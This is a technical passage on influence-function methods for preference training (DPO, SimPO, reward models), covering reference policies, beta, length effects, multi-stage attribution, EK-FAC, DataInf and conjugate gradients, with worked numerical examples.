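In ordinary DPO, the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so $d_\theta$ equals $d_{\text{ref}}$ for every pair. Whatever the value of $d_{\text{ref}}$, every margin is then 0, every weight is 0.5 and every pair has a loss of 0.69, so the reference policy has no effect on the scores at this point.

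Scores computed at the starting point can still differ because the gradient differences $u$ have different lengths and directions. A careless label may stand out because its $u$ points away from the direction that would improve the result on the query. But its weight doesn't help identify it, and swapping the label would reverse the gradient without changing its length. The weights become informative only once the policy has learned enough to rank some pairs differently from their labels. The starting point is also far from the minimum that the classical derivation assumes. Zhang and colleagues compute their scores from checkpoints saved after at least one epoch of DPO.

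A developer can also choose a reference policy that differs from the starting policy. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested two stronger models as references. Mistral-v0.2 was the best reference for a policy fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, but it did not improve Tulu-2-7B, which did best with Llama 3. In such runs, the preference pairs have unequal weights from the first step, and those weights reflect the reference model's preferences.

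### What beta does

The constant $\beta$ appears in front of the gradient and inside the margin. The factor in front matters less than it seems to. A pair-to-pair score contains $\beta^2$, but so does the Gauss-Newton matrix, which the formula inverts. Let $S$ be that matrix without its factor of $\beta^2$, so that $G = \beta^2 S$. With damping $\lambda$,

$$\beta^2\, u_q^\top\big(\beta^2 S + \lambda I\big)^{-1}u_k = u_q^\top\Big(S + \frac{\lambda}{\beta^2} I\Big)^{-1}u_k.$$

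Without damping, the outer $\beta$ cancels. With damping, a smaller $\beta$ makes the damping stronger relative to the curvature. A damping of 0.01 acts like a damping of 1 on $S$ when $\beta$ is 0.1, and like a damping of 100 when $\beta$ is 0.01. Dividing the damping by 100 when $\beta$ drops from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore keeps the balance the same. If the damping is much larger than the curvature, the scores become rescaled dot products between gradients.

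$\beta$ scales the margin, so it controls how quickly the weights spread out. A margin of 3 requires a shift of 30 in the log-probability difference when $\beta$ is 0.1, and a shift of 300 when $\beta$ is 0.01. If $\beta$ is very small and the policy has moved only moderately, nearly every pair still has a weight close to one half, and the choice of reference policy hardly affects the scores.

This comparison holds the policy fixed, but training with a different $\beta$ also produces a different policy. Pan and colleagues note that a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference and can limit its improvement, while a small one can let the model degrade. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* found that the best values of $\beta$ were 0.01 or 0.02 when the supervised model was its own reference, and larger when the reference was a stronger model that suited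 the policy. Influence scores from runs with different values of $\beta$ therefore describe different models, so rescaling cannot make them equivalent.

### Why long responses produce large gradients

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so $g^+$ and $g^-$ are also sums over tokens. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 50. If all the token gradients are equally long, $g^+$ is six times as long as $g^-$ when they point the same way, and about 2.4 times as long when they point in unrelated directions. As *SimPO* (2024) points out, DPO does not correct for this, and long responses can dominate training.

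The reference policy corrects for length only in the margin. If both models give tokens an average log-probability of −1, the longer response has a log-probability of −300 and the shorter one −50. Both $d_\theta$ and $d_{\text{ref}}$ are then −250, and subtracting $d_{\text{ref}}$ from $d_\theta$ gives a margin of 0. This works because the two models share a baseline. The gradient has no such subtraction, because the reference policy contributes nothing to it.

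The weight of a pair also changes faster when its responses are long. If training raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response by 0.1, the total rises by 30 for a 300-token response and by 5 for a 50-token response. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected response unchanged, the margins rise to 3 and 0.5, and the weights fall to 0.047 and 0.378. A pair with a long chosen response may therefore dominate early in training and count for much less later, if the model learns to fit it.

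In the Luxembourg pair from the opening section, the short answer was the preferred one. If both answers open with the same sentence, its token gradients cancel, and $u$ is the gradient for ending the answer there minus the gradients for the tokens of the longer continuation. Training on the pair makes the model more likely to stop early and lowers the probability of every statement in the continuation, including the true ones. Rescaling the whole gradient to a standard length, as cosine similarity does, would not change its direction.

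### Should the reference stay fixed?

Everything so far treats the reference policy as a constant. That is correct for estimating what would have happened if a pair had counted more during DPO and nothing before DPO had changed. But the reference policy is usually a supervised fine-tuned model with its own training data. Removing a supervised example and rerunning the whole pipeline would change the reference policy, and with it every margin in the DPO stage.

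Some pipelines use the same preference pairs to train the reference policy and then to run DPO. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on the chosen responses from about 100,000 pairs, then used the full pairs for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues also recommend fitting the reference policy to the chosen responses when no supervised model is available. In either case, deleting a pair from the dataset changes the reference policy as well as the DPO loss.

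A chosen response can have opposite effects in supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Imitating a mildly toxic response teaches the model toxicity, but preferring it to a more toxic one teaches the model to avoid toxicity. Using an automatic detector, Li and colleagues measured an average toxicity of 0.13 for the chosen responses in their data and 0.18 for the rejected ones. They suggest this is why toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell after DPO, although the changes were small enough to be noise.

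The pattern was clearer for stereotypical bias. The share of biased statements that the models agreed with rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8 over the whole pipeline, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. A developer who looked only at DPO scores with a fixed reference would miss most of the data's effect on this bias. Li and colleagues compute separate scores for each stage and treat the supervised model as a constant in the DPO loss. Their scores for the supervised stage estimate an example's effect on the model at the end of that stage, so they do not include its later effect through the DPO reference.

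### Letting the reference move

The effect of a moving reference follows from differentiating both stages. Let $\phi$ be the parameters of the reference policy, and let $z$ be a supervised example that gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The classical formula gives the movement of the reference policy:

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon} = -H_{\text{sft}}^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_{\text{sft}}(z),$$

where $H_{\text{sft}}$ is the Hessian of the supervised loss. The DPO stage then minimizes its average loss $L(\theta, \phi)$ over $\theta$. At the minimum, the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is zero, and it must stay zero as $\phi$ moves. Differentiating this condition gives

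$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + C\,\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} C\,\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon}.$$

The new ingredient is the cross-derivative $C = \partial^2 L/\partial\theta\,\partial\phi$, which describes how the policy's gradient changes when the reference policy moves. For the DPO loss it has a simple form. Let $v$ be the counterpart of $u$ in the reference policy, meaning the gradient of $d_{\text{ref}}$ with respect to $\phi$. The margin contains $-\beta d_{\text{ref}}$, so its derivative with respect to $\phi$ is $-\beta v$, and

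$$C = -\frac{\beta^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(m_i)\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

$C$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ with a minus sign and one $u$ replaced by $v$. If the policy has not moved far from the reference, $v$ is close to $u$ and $C$ is close to $-G$. If we also approximate the Hessian by $G$, then $d\theta/d\epsilon \approx d\phi/d\epsilon$, so the policy's parameters change by approximately the same amount as the reference's.

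If the log-probability differences are linear in the parameters, the DPO loss depends only on $\theta - \phi$, the difference between the policy's parameters and the reference policy's. Shifting the reference parameters by any amount then shifts the best policy's parameters by exactly the same amount, and no margin changes.

This affects the choice of query. A query that contains the reference policy changes through both sets of parameters, so the full score is

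$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \nabla_\theta Q^\top \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\phi Q^\top \frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon}.$$

If $Q$ is the DPO loss on validation pairs, the two terms cancel in the linear case, and every supervised example gets a score of zero, even though the examples may have changed the model a great deal. The DPO loss only compares the policy with a reference that moved the same way, so it does not reflect the change. If $Q$ is the log-probability of a flattering answer, there is no second term, and the scores include the full effect of the supervised data.

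### Published multi-stage methods

*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) derived the cross-derivative formula before DPO existed, for a network whose pretrained embeddings stay frozen while a new task-specific part trains on top. Like those embeddings, a DPO reference policy comes from an earlier training stage, stays fixed during the later one, and affects the later loss. Substituting the reference policy for the embeddings in the paper's theorem gives the formula above.

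In DPO the earlier model also serves as the policy's starting point, which the theorem does not cover. If the later loss had a single minimum, training would reach it from any starting point, and the earlier data would have no influence through the starting point. But deep networks usually end up near where they started, so Chen and colleagues treat starting points separately, adding a small penalty on the distance between the final and initial weights. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models of up to three billion parameters.

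Bao and colleagues add the penalty afterwards as an assumption, since fine-tuning did not include it. They support this assumption with two pairs of models whose weights moved by no more than 8% of their original norm. They then tested whether the scores could trace a fine-tuned model's factual answers to the sentences that state those facts. The multi-stage scores beat single-stage ones at small damping values, but at a damping of 0.0001 both came close to plain gradient dot products. Even the best results were far from perfect retrieval.

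Adding a penalty of $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\phi\rVert^2$ to the DPO loss combines the two routes:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = (H+\alpha I)^{-1}(\alpha I - C)\,\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon}.$$

When $C = -G$ and $H = G$, the two matrices cancel and the policy again moves exactly as much as the reference. The penalty accounts for this movement in directions where the preference pairs provide no curvature, and the cross-derivative accounts for it in directions where they do.

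Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, do not assume that training has reached a minimum. They object that an ordinary influence function computed on the combined data of two stages treats the final model as optimal for both, although later training may have undone some of what the model learned earlier. Their method, SOURCE, follows a small change in the parameters through the training steps. Each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the change by $I - \eta H$, so $K$ steps multiply it by approximately $e^{-\eta K H}$. The change therefore shrinks away in directions where the loss curves sharply but persists where the loss is nearly flat.

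That factor covers the starting point, but a DPO reference also appears in the gradient at every step. Including it gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} \approx \Big[e^{-\eta K H} - \big(I - e^{-\eta K H}\big)H^{-1}C\Big]\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon}.$$

Suppose $\eta K$ times the curvature is 3 in some direction, and $C = -H$. About 5% of a change in the reference then reaches the trained policy through its starting point, and the other 95% through the loss. Applying SOURCE to the DPO stage without the extra term would underestimate the influence of supervised data by a factor of 20 in this direction. The approximation $C = -H$ gets worse as the policy moves away from its reference. None of these three papers tests its method on a DPO reference, so it is unknown how well the extended formulas predict the results of retraining.

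Experiments on whole datasets show that differences in supervised data can survive DPO. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on three supervised mixtures and then applied DPO to each. TuluTalk was the best mixture both before and after DPO. This fits the analysis above, but the supervised model was both the reference policy and the starting point for DPO, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

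*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) notes that a single training sequence is not enough to distinguish the effect of the current stage from what the model inherited. The paper compares five sequences of stages, usually with balanced data in every stage before the last. In DPO, one could separate the effects of the reference policy and the starting policy by replacing only the reference policy in one run and only the starting policy in another. *Pre-DPO* shows that the two need not be the same model.

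### Recovering the right reference in practice

With a fixed reference, an influence calculation needs only one number per pair from the reference policy, $d_{\text{ref}}$. The open-source training library TRL has an option to compute the reference log-probabilities for the whole dataset before training and then discard the reference model (documentation page *dpo trainer*). The stored values are enough for the training pairs, but query pairs from outside the dataset need their own. If the reference moves, the calculation needs the reference model itself, because $v$ is a gradient.

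The training logs cannot replace the stored values. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library records the average implicit reward separately for chosen and rejected responses. Their difference is the average margin, which does not determine the weights. If half the pairs have a margin of 0 and half have a margin of 4, the average margin is 2, which corresponds to a weight of 0.119, but the true average weight is 0.259.

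LoRA makes the reference policy easy to recover, because switching off the added matrices turns the policy back into the model it started from. This works only if DPO began with fresh matrices on top of the supervised model. If the developer used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning and then continued training the same matrices with DPO, switching them off recovers the model from before supervised fine-tuning. The margins and weights would then be wrong, although the gradients in the influence formula would still be right.

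The same confusion can arise without LoRA, because a configuration file may not name the reference. The DPO runs in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) specified no reference model, so the software used a copy of the policy from the start of DPO. The reference was the final supervised checkpoint in runs that followed supervised fine-tuning and the base Llama-3.1-8B in runs that skipped it. Another TRL option periodically mixes the current policy into the reference. No single reference then applies to the whole run, and scores that use the last one describe only the loss at the end of training.

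### Losses with a different reference, or none

SLiC, which Zhang and colleagues also study, keeps the reference policy but changes the loss to $\max(0, 1-m)$. A pair has full weight when its margin is below 1 and no weight above that, so the reference policy helps determine which pairs count. The loss consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative with respect to the margin is zero except at the corner, which makes the Gauss-Newton matrix zero too. This leaves only the damping term to invert, and the score becomes a rescaled dot product between gradients.

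SimPO removes the reference policy. Let $a^+$ and $a^-$ be the average log-probabilities per token that the policy gives to the chosen and rejected responses. The margin is

$$m = \beta\,(a^+ - a^-) - \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a target that the chosen response's lead has to exceed. The influence formula keeps its form, with $\nabla m = \beta\,(g^+/|y^+| - g^-/|y^-|)$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by length stops a response from dominating just because it has more tokens.

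Without a reference policy, the weights depend on the current policy's log-probabilities, so they can differ between examples from the first step. For example, suppose $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$, and the starting policy gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and the rejected one −1.2. The margin is −0.6 and the weight is 0.65. If the labels are swapped, the margin is −1.4 and the weight is 0.80. DPO would give both versions a starting weight of 0.5.

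Without a reference policy in the loss, the cross-derivative $C$ is zero, and supervised data can influence the final model only through the starting point of preference training. In the direction from the earlier example, 5% of a change in the supervised model would remain after preference training, compared with all of it under DPO. Pan and colleagues note that SimPO has a higher risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities. This calculation suggests one reason why.

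## How do EK-FAC, DataInf and conjugate gradients handle the curvature of a pairwise loss?

*Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the time to invert a dense curvature matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters. For a reward model with 42 million LoRA parameters, the inversion would take roughly $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

A score does not need the whole inverse, though, only its product with one vector. Once a developer has

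$$x = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla Q$$

for the query gradient $\nabla Q$, the score of pair $k$ is $-x^\top \nabla \ell_k$, a single dot product. The methods below differ in how they approximate $x$. EK-FAC replaces the curvature matrix with one that is easy to invert. DataInf inverts a simple matrix for each training pair and averages the results. Conjugate gradients solve for $x$ step by step without ever writing the matrix down.

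### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each weight matrix separately and sets the curvature between layers to zero, so it cannot represent a change in one layer that compensates for a change in another.

A linear layer multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $\delta a^\top$. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) shows how this product structure leads to a compact form for the layer's share of the curvature matrix:

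$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big] = K_{\text{in}} \otimes K_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the full block has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while $K_{\text{in}}$ and $K_{\text{out}}$ together have about 34 million.

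The compact form is also easy to invert. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is how much the matrix stretches it. Each eigenvector of the Kronecker product combines one eigenvector of $K_{\text{in}}$ with one of $K_{\text{out}}$, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. Finding the eigenvectors of the two small matrices takes on the order of $10^{11}$ operations, compared with about $5 \times 10^{21}$ to invert the full block.

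The method so far is plain K-FAC, which assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of its output gradients, but *Steering by Influence* points out that they are not. Suppose a layer has one input, $a$, and one output, whose gradient is $\delta$. Half the examples have $a = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and the other half have $a = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ (2.5) by the average of $\delta^2$ (0.13) to get a curvature of 0.325, but the true average of $a^2\delta^2$ is 0.145.

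EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each of them. If the columns of $U_{\text{in}}$ and $U_{\text{out}}$ are the eigenvectors, the corrected eigenvalues are

$$\Lambda_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(U_{\text{out}}^\top\, \nabla_W \ell\; U_{\text{in}}\big)_{ij}^2\Big].$$

In the example this gives 0.145. According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), the corrected matrix is provably at least as close to the true block as K-FAC's, measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. The corrected matrix still leaves out coupling between different eigenvectors.

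*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes the damped inversion as a rotation, a rescaling and a rotation back:

$$x_W = U_{\text{out}}\left[\frac{U_{\text{out}}^\top\, \nabla_W Q\; U_{\text{in}}}{\Lambda + \lambda}\right]U_{\text{in}}^\top,$$

where the division is entry by entry. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues depend only on the model and its training data, so a developer can compute them once and reuse them for every query.

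Many EK-FAC runs cover only part of the network. *Steering by Influence* and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) both fit the curvature only for the feed-forward (MLP) layers, so their scores leave out any effect a training example has on the attention weights. Fitting only the MLP layers would not work at all for the reward model of Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, because its LoRA matrices are all in the attention layers.

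### EK-FAC for preference pairs

Published applications of EK-FAC to a Bradley-Terry or DPO loss are hard to find as of late 2026. The adaptation below is therefore derived from the form of the loss, and its accuracy on real preference data is untested.

EK-FAC averages products of gradients, so the developer has to decide which labels produce those gradients. *Steering by Influence* notes that labels sampled from the model itself give the Fisher information, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix when the loss is a negative log-likelihood. For a preference pair, this means drawing the winner from the model's own Bradley-Terry probability. The labeled response wins with probability $\sigma(m)$, which gives the gradient $-(1-\sigma(m))\nabla m$. Otherwise the other response wins, and the gradient is $\sigma(m)\nabla m$. The average product of the gradient with itself is

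$$\Big[\sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2 + \big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\sigma(m)^2\Big]\nabla m\,\nabla m^\top = \sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^\top,$$

which is the pair's term in $G$. With only two possible outcomes, there is no need to sample at all. Computing $\nabla m$ and multiplying it by $\sqrt{\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))}$ gives the same average without the noise.

Under DPO, the sampled label is still the winner of the pair. Code written for ordinary language modeling would instead sample a new token at every position. That gives the curvature of the next-token loss, a different matrix that does not depend on the reference policy.

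The next complication is that two sequences pass through the same weights. Redefine $\delta_t$ as the gradient of a response's own score with respect to the layer's output at token $t$. For DPO, the score is $\beta$ times the response's log-probability. The margin's gradient for one weight matrix is then a difference between two sums:

$$\nabla_W m = \sum_{t \,\in\, (x,\,y^+)} \delta_t a_t^\top \;-\; \sum_{s \,\in\, (x,\,y^-)} \delta_s a_s^\top.$$

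The gradient for a preference pair is a sum over the tokens of both responses, so its outer product with itself contains cross-terms between tokens, including tokens from different responses. K-FAC in its usual form for sequences treats tokens as independent and drops all of these cross-terms.

This has some justification in next-token prediction, where each token has its own sampled label, so the cross-terms between the losses of different tokens average to zero. A preference pair has only one label, which multiplies the gradient of every token in both responses by the same number. Multiplying the gradient by itself cancels the sign of that number, so the cross-terms remain whichever label is sampled.

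Those cross-terms cancel the content that both responses share. Suppose the chosen response's score has a slope of 1.0 along some direction and the rejected response's score has a slope of 0.9, so the margin's slope is 0.1. If both responses are equally likely to win, the pair's true curvature along that direction is $0.25 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0025$. Without the cross-term, the estimate is $0.25 \times (1.0^2 + 0.9^2) \approx 0.45$, about 180 times too large. At a damping of 0.001, the inverse should multiply a gradient in this direction by 286, but without the cross-term it multiplies the gradient by only 2.2.

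Omitting the cross-terms from K-FAC does the most harm when the two responses are nearly the same, as in the coding pairs of Xie and colleagues. Such pairs have small gradients, which the inverse curvature should compensate for, but K-FAC without the cross-terms would remove most of that compensation.

EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction can fix much of the error caused by omitting the cross-terms between the two responses' gradients, provided that the program adds the two gradients before squaring. $\Lambda$ then includes the cross-terms along each eigenvector. The eigenvectors still come from factors computed without the cross-terms, so they may be poor directions for the pairwise loss.

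A partial fix is possible because the two sequences share a prompt. A left-to-right language model computes the same inputs $a_t$ for the prompt tokens in both sequences, so each prompt token contributes $(\delta_t^+ - \delta_t^-)\,a_t^\top$ to the margin's gradient. Taking the difference $\delta_t^+ - \delta_t^-$ before building $K_{\text{out}}$ keeps the cross-term for every prompt token.

### DataInf

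Min and colleagues used DataInf for their reward models. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li and colleagues used it with both the Bradley-Terry and the DPO loss. DataInf starts from an average of gradient products and swaps the order of averaging and inverting:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\ell_i\nabla\ell_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\nabla\ell_i\nabla\ell_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

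Each matrix on the right consists of one gradient's product with itself plus damping, and the inverse of such a matrix has a closed form:

$$\big(\nabla\ell_i\nabla\ell_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I - \frac{\nabla\ell_i\nabla\ell_i^\top}{\lambda + \lVert\nabla\ell_i\rVert^2}\Big).$$

Putting this into the influence formula leaves only dot products:

$$\mathcal{I}(k) \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(\nabla Q\cdot\nabla\ell_i)\,(\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla\ell_k)}{\lambda + \lVert\nabla\ell_i\rVert^2} \;-\; \nabla Q\cdot\nabla\ell_k\right].$$

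DataInf applies this formula to each layer separately, with its own $\lambda$, and adds up the results. The last term is the dot product between the query gradient and the pair's gradient. The sum in the formula corrects this dot product for other training pairs whose gradients point in the same direction.

Having two responses per example is not a problem here because each $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the whole pair's loss, so all the cross-terms that K-FAC drops are present within a layer.

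The swap can only overestimate the inverse curvature, because an average of inverses is never smaller than the inverse of the average. For example, with one parameter, a damping of 0.1, and two pairs with curvatures of 0.1 and 0.9, the average curvature is 0.5, so the correct multiplier is $1/0.6 = 1.67$. DataInf instead averages $1/0.2$ and $1/1.0$ and gets 3.

With many parameters, the gap can be much wider. In any direction, DataInf multiplies a gradient by $\frac{1}{\lambda}(1-s)$, where $s$ is at most the average squared cosine between that direction and the training gradients. Suppose each layer gradient has a squared length of 1,000, and the gradients are spread evenly over 1,000 directions. The curvature is then 1 in each of those directions, so the correct multiplier with $\lambda = 0.1$ is 0.91. The average squared cosine is only 0.001, so DataInf's multiplier is 9.99, almost the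 same as the 10 it would use with no curvature. DataInf therefore differs from a plain dot product mainly in directions that a large share of the pairs have in common. A general preference for longer answers could be one such direction, if enough pairs show it.

The published error bound grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. Min and colleagues state it as a sum over layers and Li and colleagues as a maximum, which differ by at most a factor of $L$ for a model with $L$ layers. For a rank-16 LoRA adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the bound is about 16,000 times smaller than for the matrix itself. As Min and colleagues point out, though, the bound covers only the worst case, and measuring the actual error would require an exact calculation that is infeasible for a large language model.

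Li and colleagues trained all the weights of their models rather than LoRA matrices, so they used matrix factorization to convert the models to LoRA form before scoring. Their scores therefore describe small changes to low-rank matrices that did not exist during training. Training could also move the weights in directions that those matrices cannot represent.

LoRA helps EK-FAC much less. The adapter's inputs and outputs are still vectors of length 4,096, so EK-FAC needs a 4,096 by 4,096 factor for each. Together, these factors contain about 256 times as many numbers as the adapter has parameters.

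### Actual labels or sampled labels

Min and colleagues and Li and colleagues use DataInf with a curvature matrix built from the loss gradients on the actual labels. A pair's gradient is $-(1-\sigma(m))\nabla m$, and its outer product with itself is $(1-\sigma(m))^2\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^\top$. The pair's weight is therefore $(1-\sigma(m))^2$, which is $e^{-m}$ times the weight of $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ it would have in the Gauss-Newton matrix.

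| Margin $m$ | Gauss-Newton weight | Actual-label weight | Ratio $e^{-m}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.907 | 20.1 |
| −1 | 0.197 | 0.534 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.072 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

If labelers choose each response as often as the model predicts, the two weights agree on average. They differ when labelers are careless or biased in ways the model has not learned, which is when a developer most wants influence scores. They also differ when a model has trained for several epochs and fits most of its pairs by a wide margin. The curvature computed from the actual labels is then nearly zero, so the damping term dominates.

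Suppose 5% of the pairs are carelessly labeled, and each has a margin of −3 and a margin gradient of length 1 along a direction that only these pairs share. The Gauss-Newton curvature in that direction is $0.05 \times 0.045 = 0.0023$, and the actual-label curvature is 0.045. With a damping of 0.01, exact inversion gives multipliers of 82 and 18, respectively. Using the actual labels would therefore cut the careless pairs' scores by a factor of about 4.5, because it would greatly overstate how much the other careless pairs limit the effect of removing one.

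DataInf is not very sensitive to this choice. Its multiplier in the example is 95 with actual labels and 96 with Gauss-Newton weights. DataInf divides each pair's contribution by roughly the pair's own squared gradient length, which cancels most of the weight. Averaging inverses instead of inverting the average has already removed most of the curvature's effect, so changing the weights makes little difference. The choice matters more for EK-FAC and other methods that invert the average.

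A developer can still correct the weight by multiplying each stored gradient by $e^{m/2}$, which changes it from $(1-\sigma(m))^2$ to $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$. This requires one margin per pair and no further gradient computations. Only the gradients used to estimate the curvature should be corrected. The gradient $\nabla\ell_k$ of the pair being scored must still be computed with the pair's actual label.

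The earlier example with two features, length and quality, shows the two changes separately. All columns below use the same parameters and damping of 0.1.

| Pair | Gauss-Newton, exact inverse | Actual labels, exact inverse | Actual labels, DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (longer, equally good response chosen) | +0.63 | +0.82 | +1.94 |
| B (shorter, better response chosen) | −0.39 | −0.62 | −1.31 |
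| C (longer, worse response chosen) | +1.41 | +1.99 | +4.50 |

DataInf's scores are about three times too large here, mostly because of the swap. The signs and the order of the pairs stay the same, so a developer could still use the scores to choose which pair to reread first, but they would be misleading as predictions of how much the loss will change.

### Compressing the gradients

In DataInf, every pair's score depends on a sum over all training pairs. A program can either store all the gradients or compute them twice, once for the sum and once for the scores. For the model that Min and colleagues trained, storing the gradients for 100,000 pairs takes 15.6 terabytes.

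Min and colleagues compress the gradients instead, with a method called OPORP (one permutation, one random projection). It works in three steps:

1. Shuffle the roughly 42 million entries of the gradient into a random order.
2. Multiply each entry by a random sign, +1 or −1.
3. Cut the result into 65,536 bins of about 640 entries each, and add up the entries in each bin.

The result is a vector of 65,536 numbers, which takes 256 kilobytes instead of 160 megabytes. Every gradient has to use the same shuffle and the same signs.

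The dot product of two compressed vectors equals the original dot product plus the products of mismatched entries that fell into the same bin. Each mismatched product has a random sign, so their expected total is zero and the compressed dot product is correct on average. For two nearly perpendicular gradients, the typical error in the cosine is about $1/\sqrt{65{,}536}$, or 0.004. This error barely changes a cosine of 0.2, but it is too large to reliably detect a cosine of 0.001.

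For 100,000 pairs, compression reduced gradient storage to 24.4 gigabytes. Computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds. Plain DataInf, which computes gradients in two rounds, took 28.8 hours. The advantage grows with each further query because the compressed training gradients are already on disk. For example, checking the same dataset for flattery after checking it for length requires only the new query's gradients and another short calculation.

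The compressed scores stayed close to those of plain DataInf. In the flattery experiment, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93 and detected biased labels about equally well. This comparison measures only the error from compression, since both sets share the error from DataInf's swap of inversion and averaging.

### Conjugate gradients

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias take a more direct route for their reward model. They look for the vector $x$ that solves

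$$(H + \lambda I)\,x = \nabla Q,$$

which is the same as minimizing the quadratic function $\frac{1}{2}x^\top(H+\lambda I)x - \nabla Q^\top x$. The conjugate gradient method starts at $x = 0$ and keeps a residual, the part of $\nabla Q$ that the current $x$ does not yet account for. At each step it does the following:

1. Multiply the current search direction $p$ by $H + \lambda I$.
2. Move $x$ along $p$ to the lowest point of the quadratic in that direction.
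3. Update the residual.
4. Choose a new direction from the residual and the old direction, so that later steps do not undo earlier progress.

Conjugate gradients needs only the product $Hp$, not the matrix $H$ itself. Double backpropagation computes this product by differentiating the loss, taking the dot product of the gradient with $p$, and differentiating the resulting number. This takes a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary gradient. The method has to store only a few vectors, each with one entry per trained parameter.

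For preference pairs, the matrix-vector product in conjugate gradients includes the cross-terms between the two responses and the curvature between layers, without any independence assumption. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias use the full Hessian rather than the Gauss-Newton matrix, which follows the classical formula more closely but allows negative curvature. If $p^\top(H+\lambda I)p$ is negative for some search direction $p$, the quadratic has no minimum along $p$, and the usual step goes toward a maximum.

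In the two-feature example with the Gauss-Newton matrix, the exact solution is $(1.16, -0.50)$. Conjugate gradients reach $(1.13, -0.56)$ after one step and the exact solution after two. In exact arithmetic, the method never needs more steps than there are parameters. A large model needs far fewer, but the number rises with the ratio of the largest damped curvature to the smallest. If the largest curvature is 100 and the damping is 0.01, this ratio can be about 10,000, and the standard bound guarantees an error below 1% only after about 265 steps. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that a good approximation for a single query may take thousands of steps.

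Each of these steps should use the whole training set, which takes a lot of compute. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias instead average over 20 training pairs and draw a new batch of 20 at every step. The matrix therefore changes at every step, but conjugate gradients compute each direction and residual assuming that it stays the same. As a result, the stored residual no longer equals the true error, so the program may stop too early or continue without improving.

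A batch of 20 also estimates curvature poorly in directions where few pairs have any. Suppose one pair in a thousand has a curvature of 10 in some direction and the rest have none. The average curvature is 0.01, and with a damping of 0.01 the correct multiplier is 50. About 98% of batches contain no such pair and give a multiplier of 100. A batch with one such pair gives a multiplier of about 2. Using one larger batch for the whole solution would make the steps consistent with each other, but the answer would still depend on which pairs were in the batch.

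Their procedure also computes more gradients than it needs. It solves a separate system for each of 100 validation pairs and recomputes the gradients of all roughly 8,500 training pairs each time, which comes to about 850,000 gradients. Their ranking uses only the average score over the validation pairs. Since $x$ depends linearly on the query gradient, solving one system for the average query gradient would give the same average scores with about 8,500 training gradients, as long as the curvature matrix is fixed.

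EK-FAC can also reduce the number of steps that conjugate gradients take, because its approximate inverse can even out the curvature before the iterations start. The October 2026 release page of EleutherAI's data attribution library *Bergson* lists such a combination under the name ASTRA.

### Sampling instead of inverting

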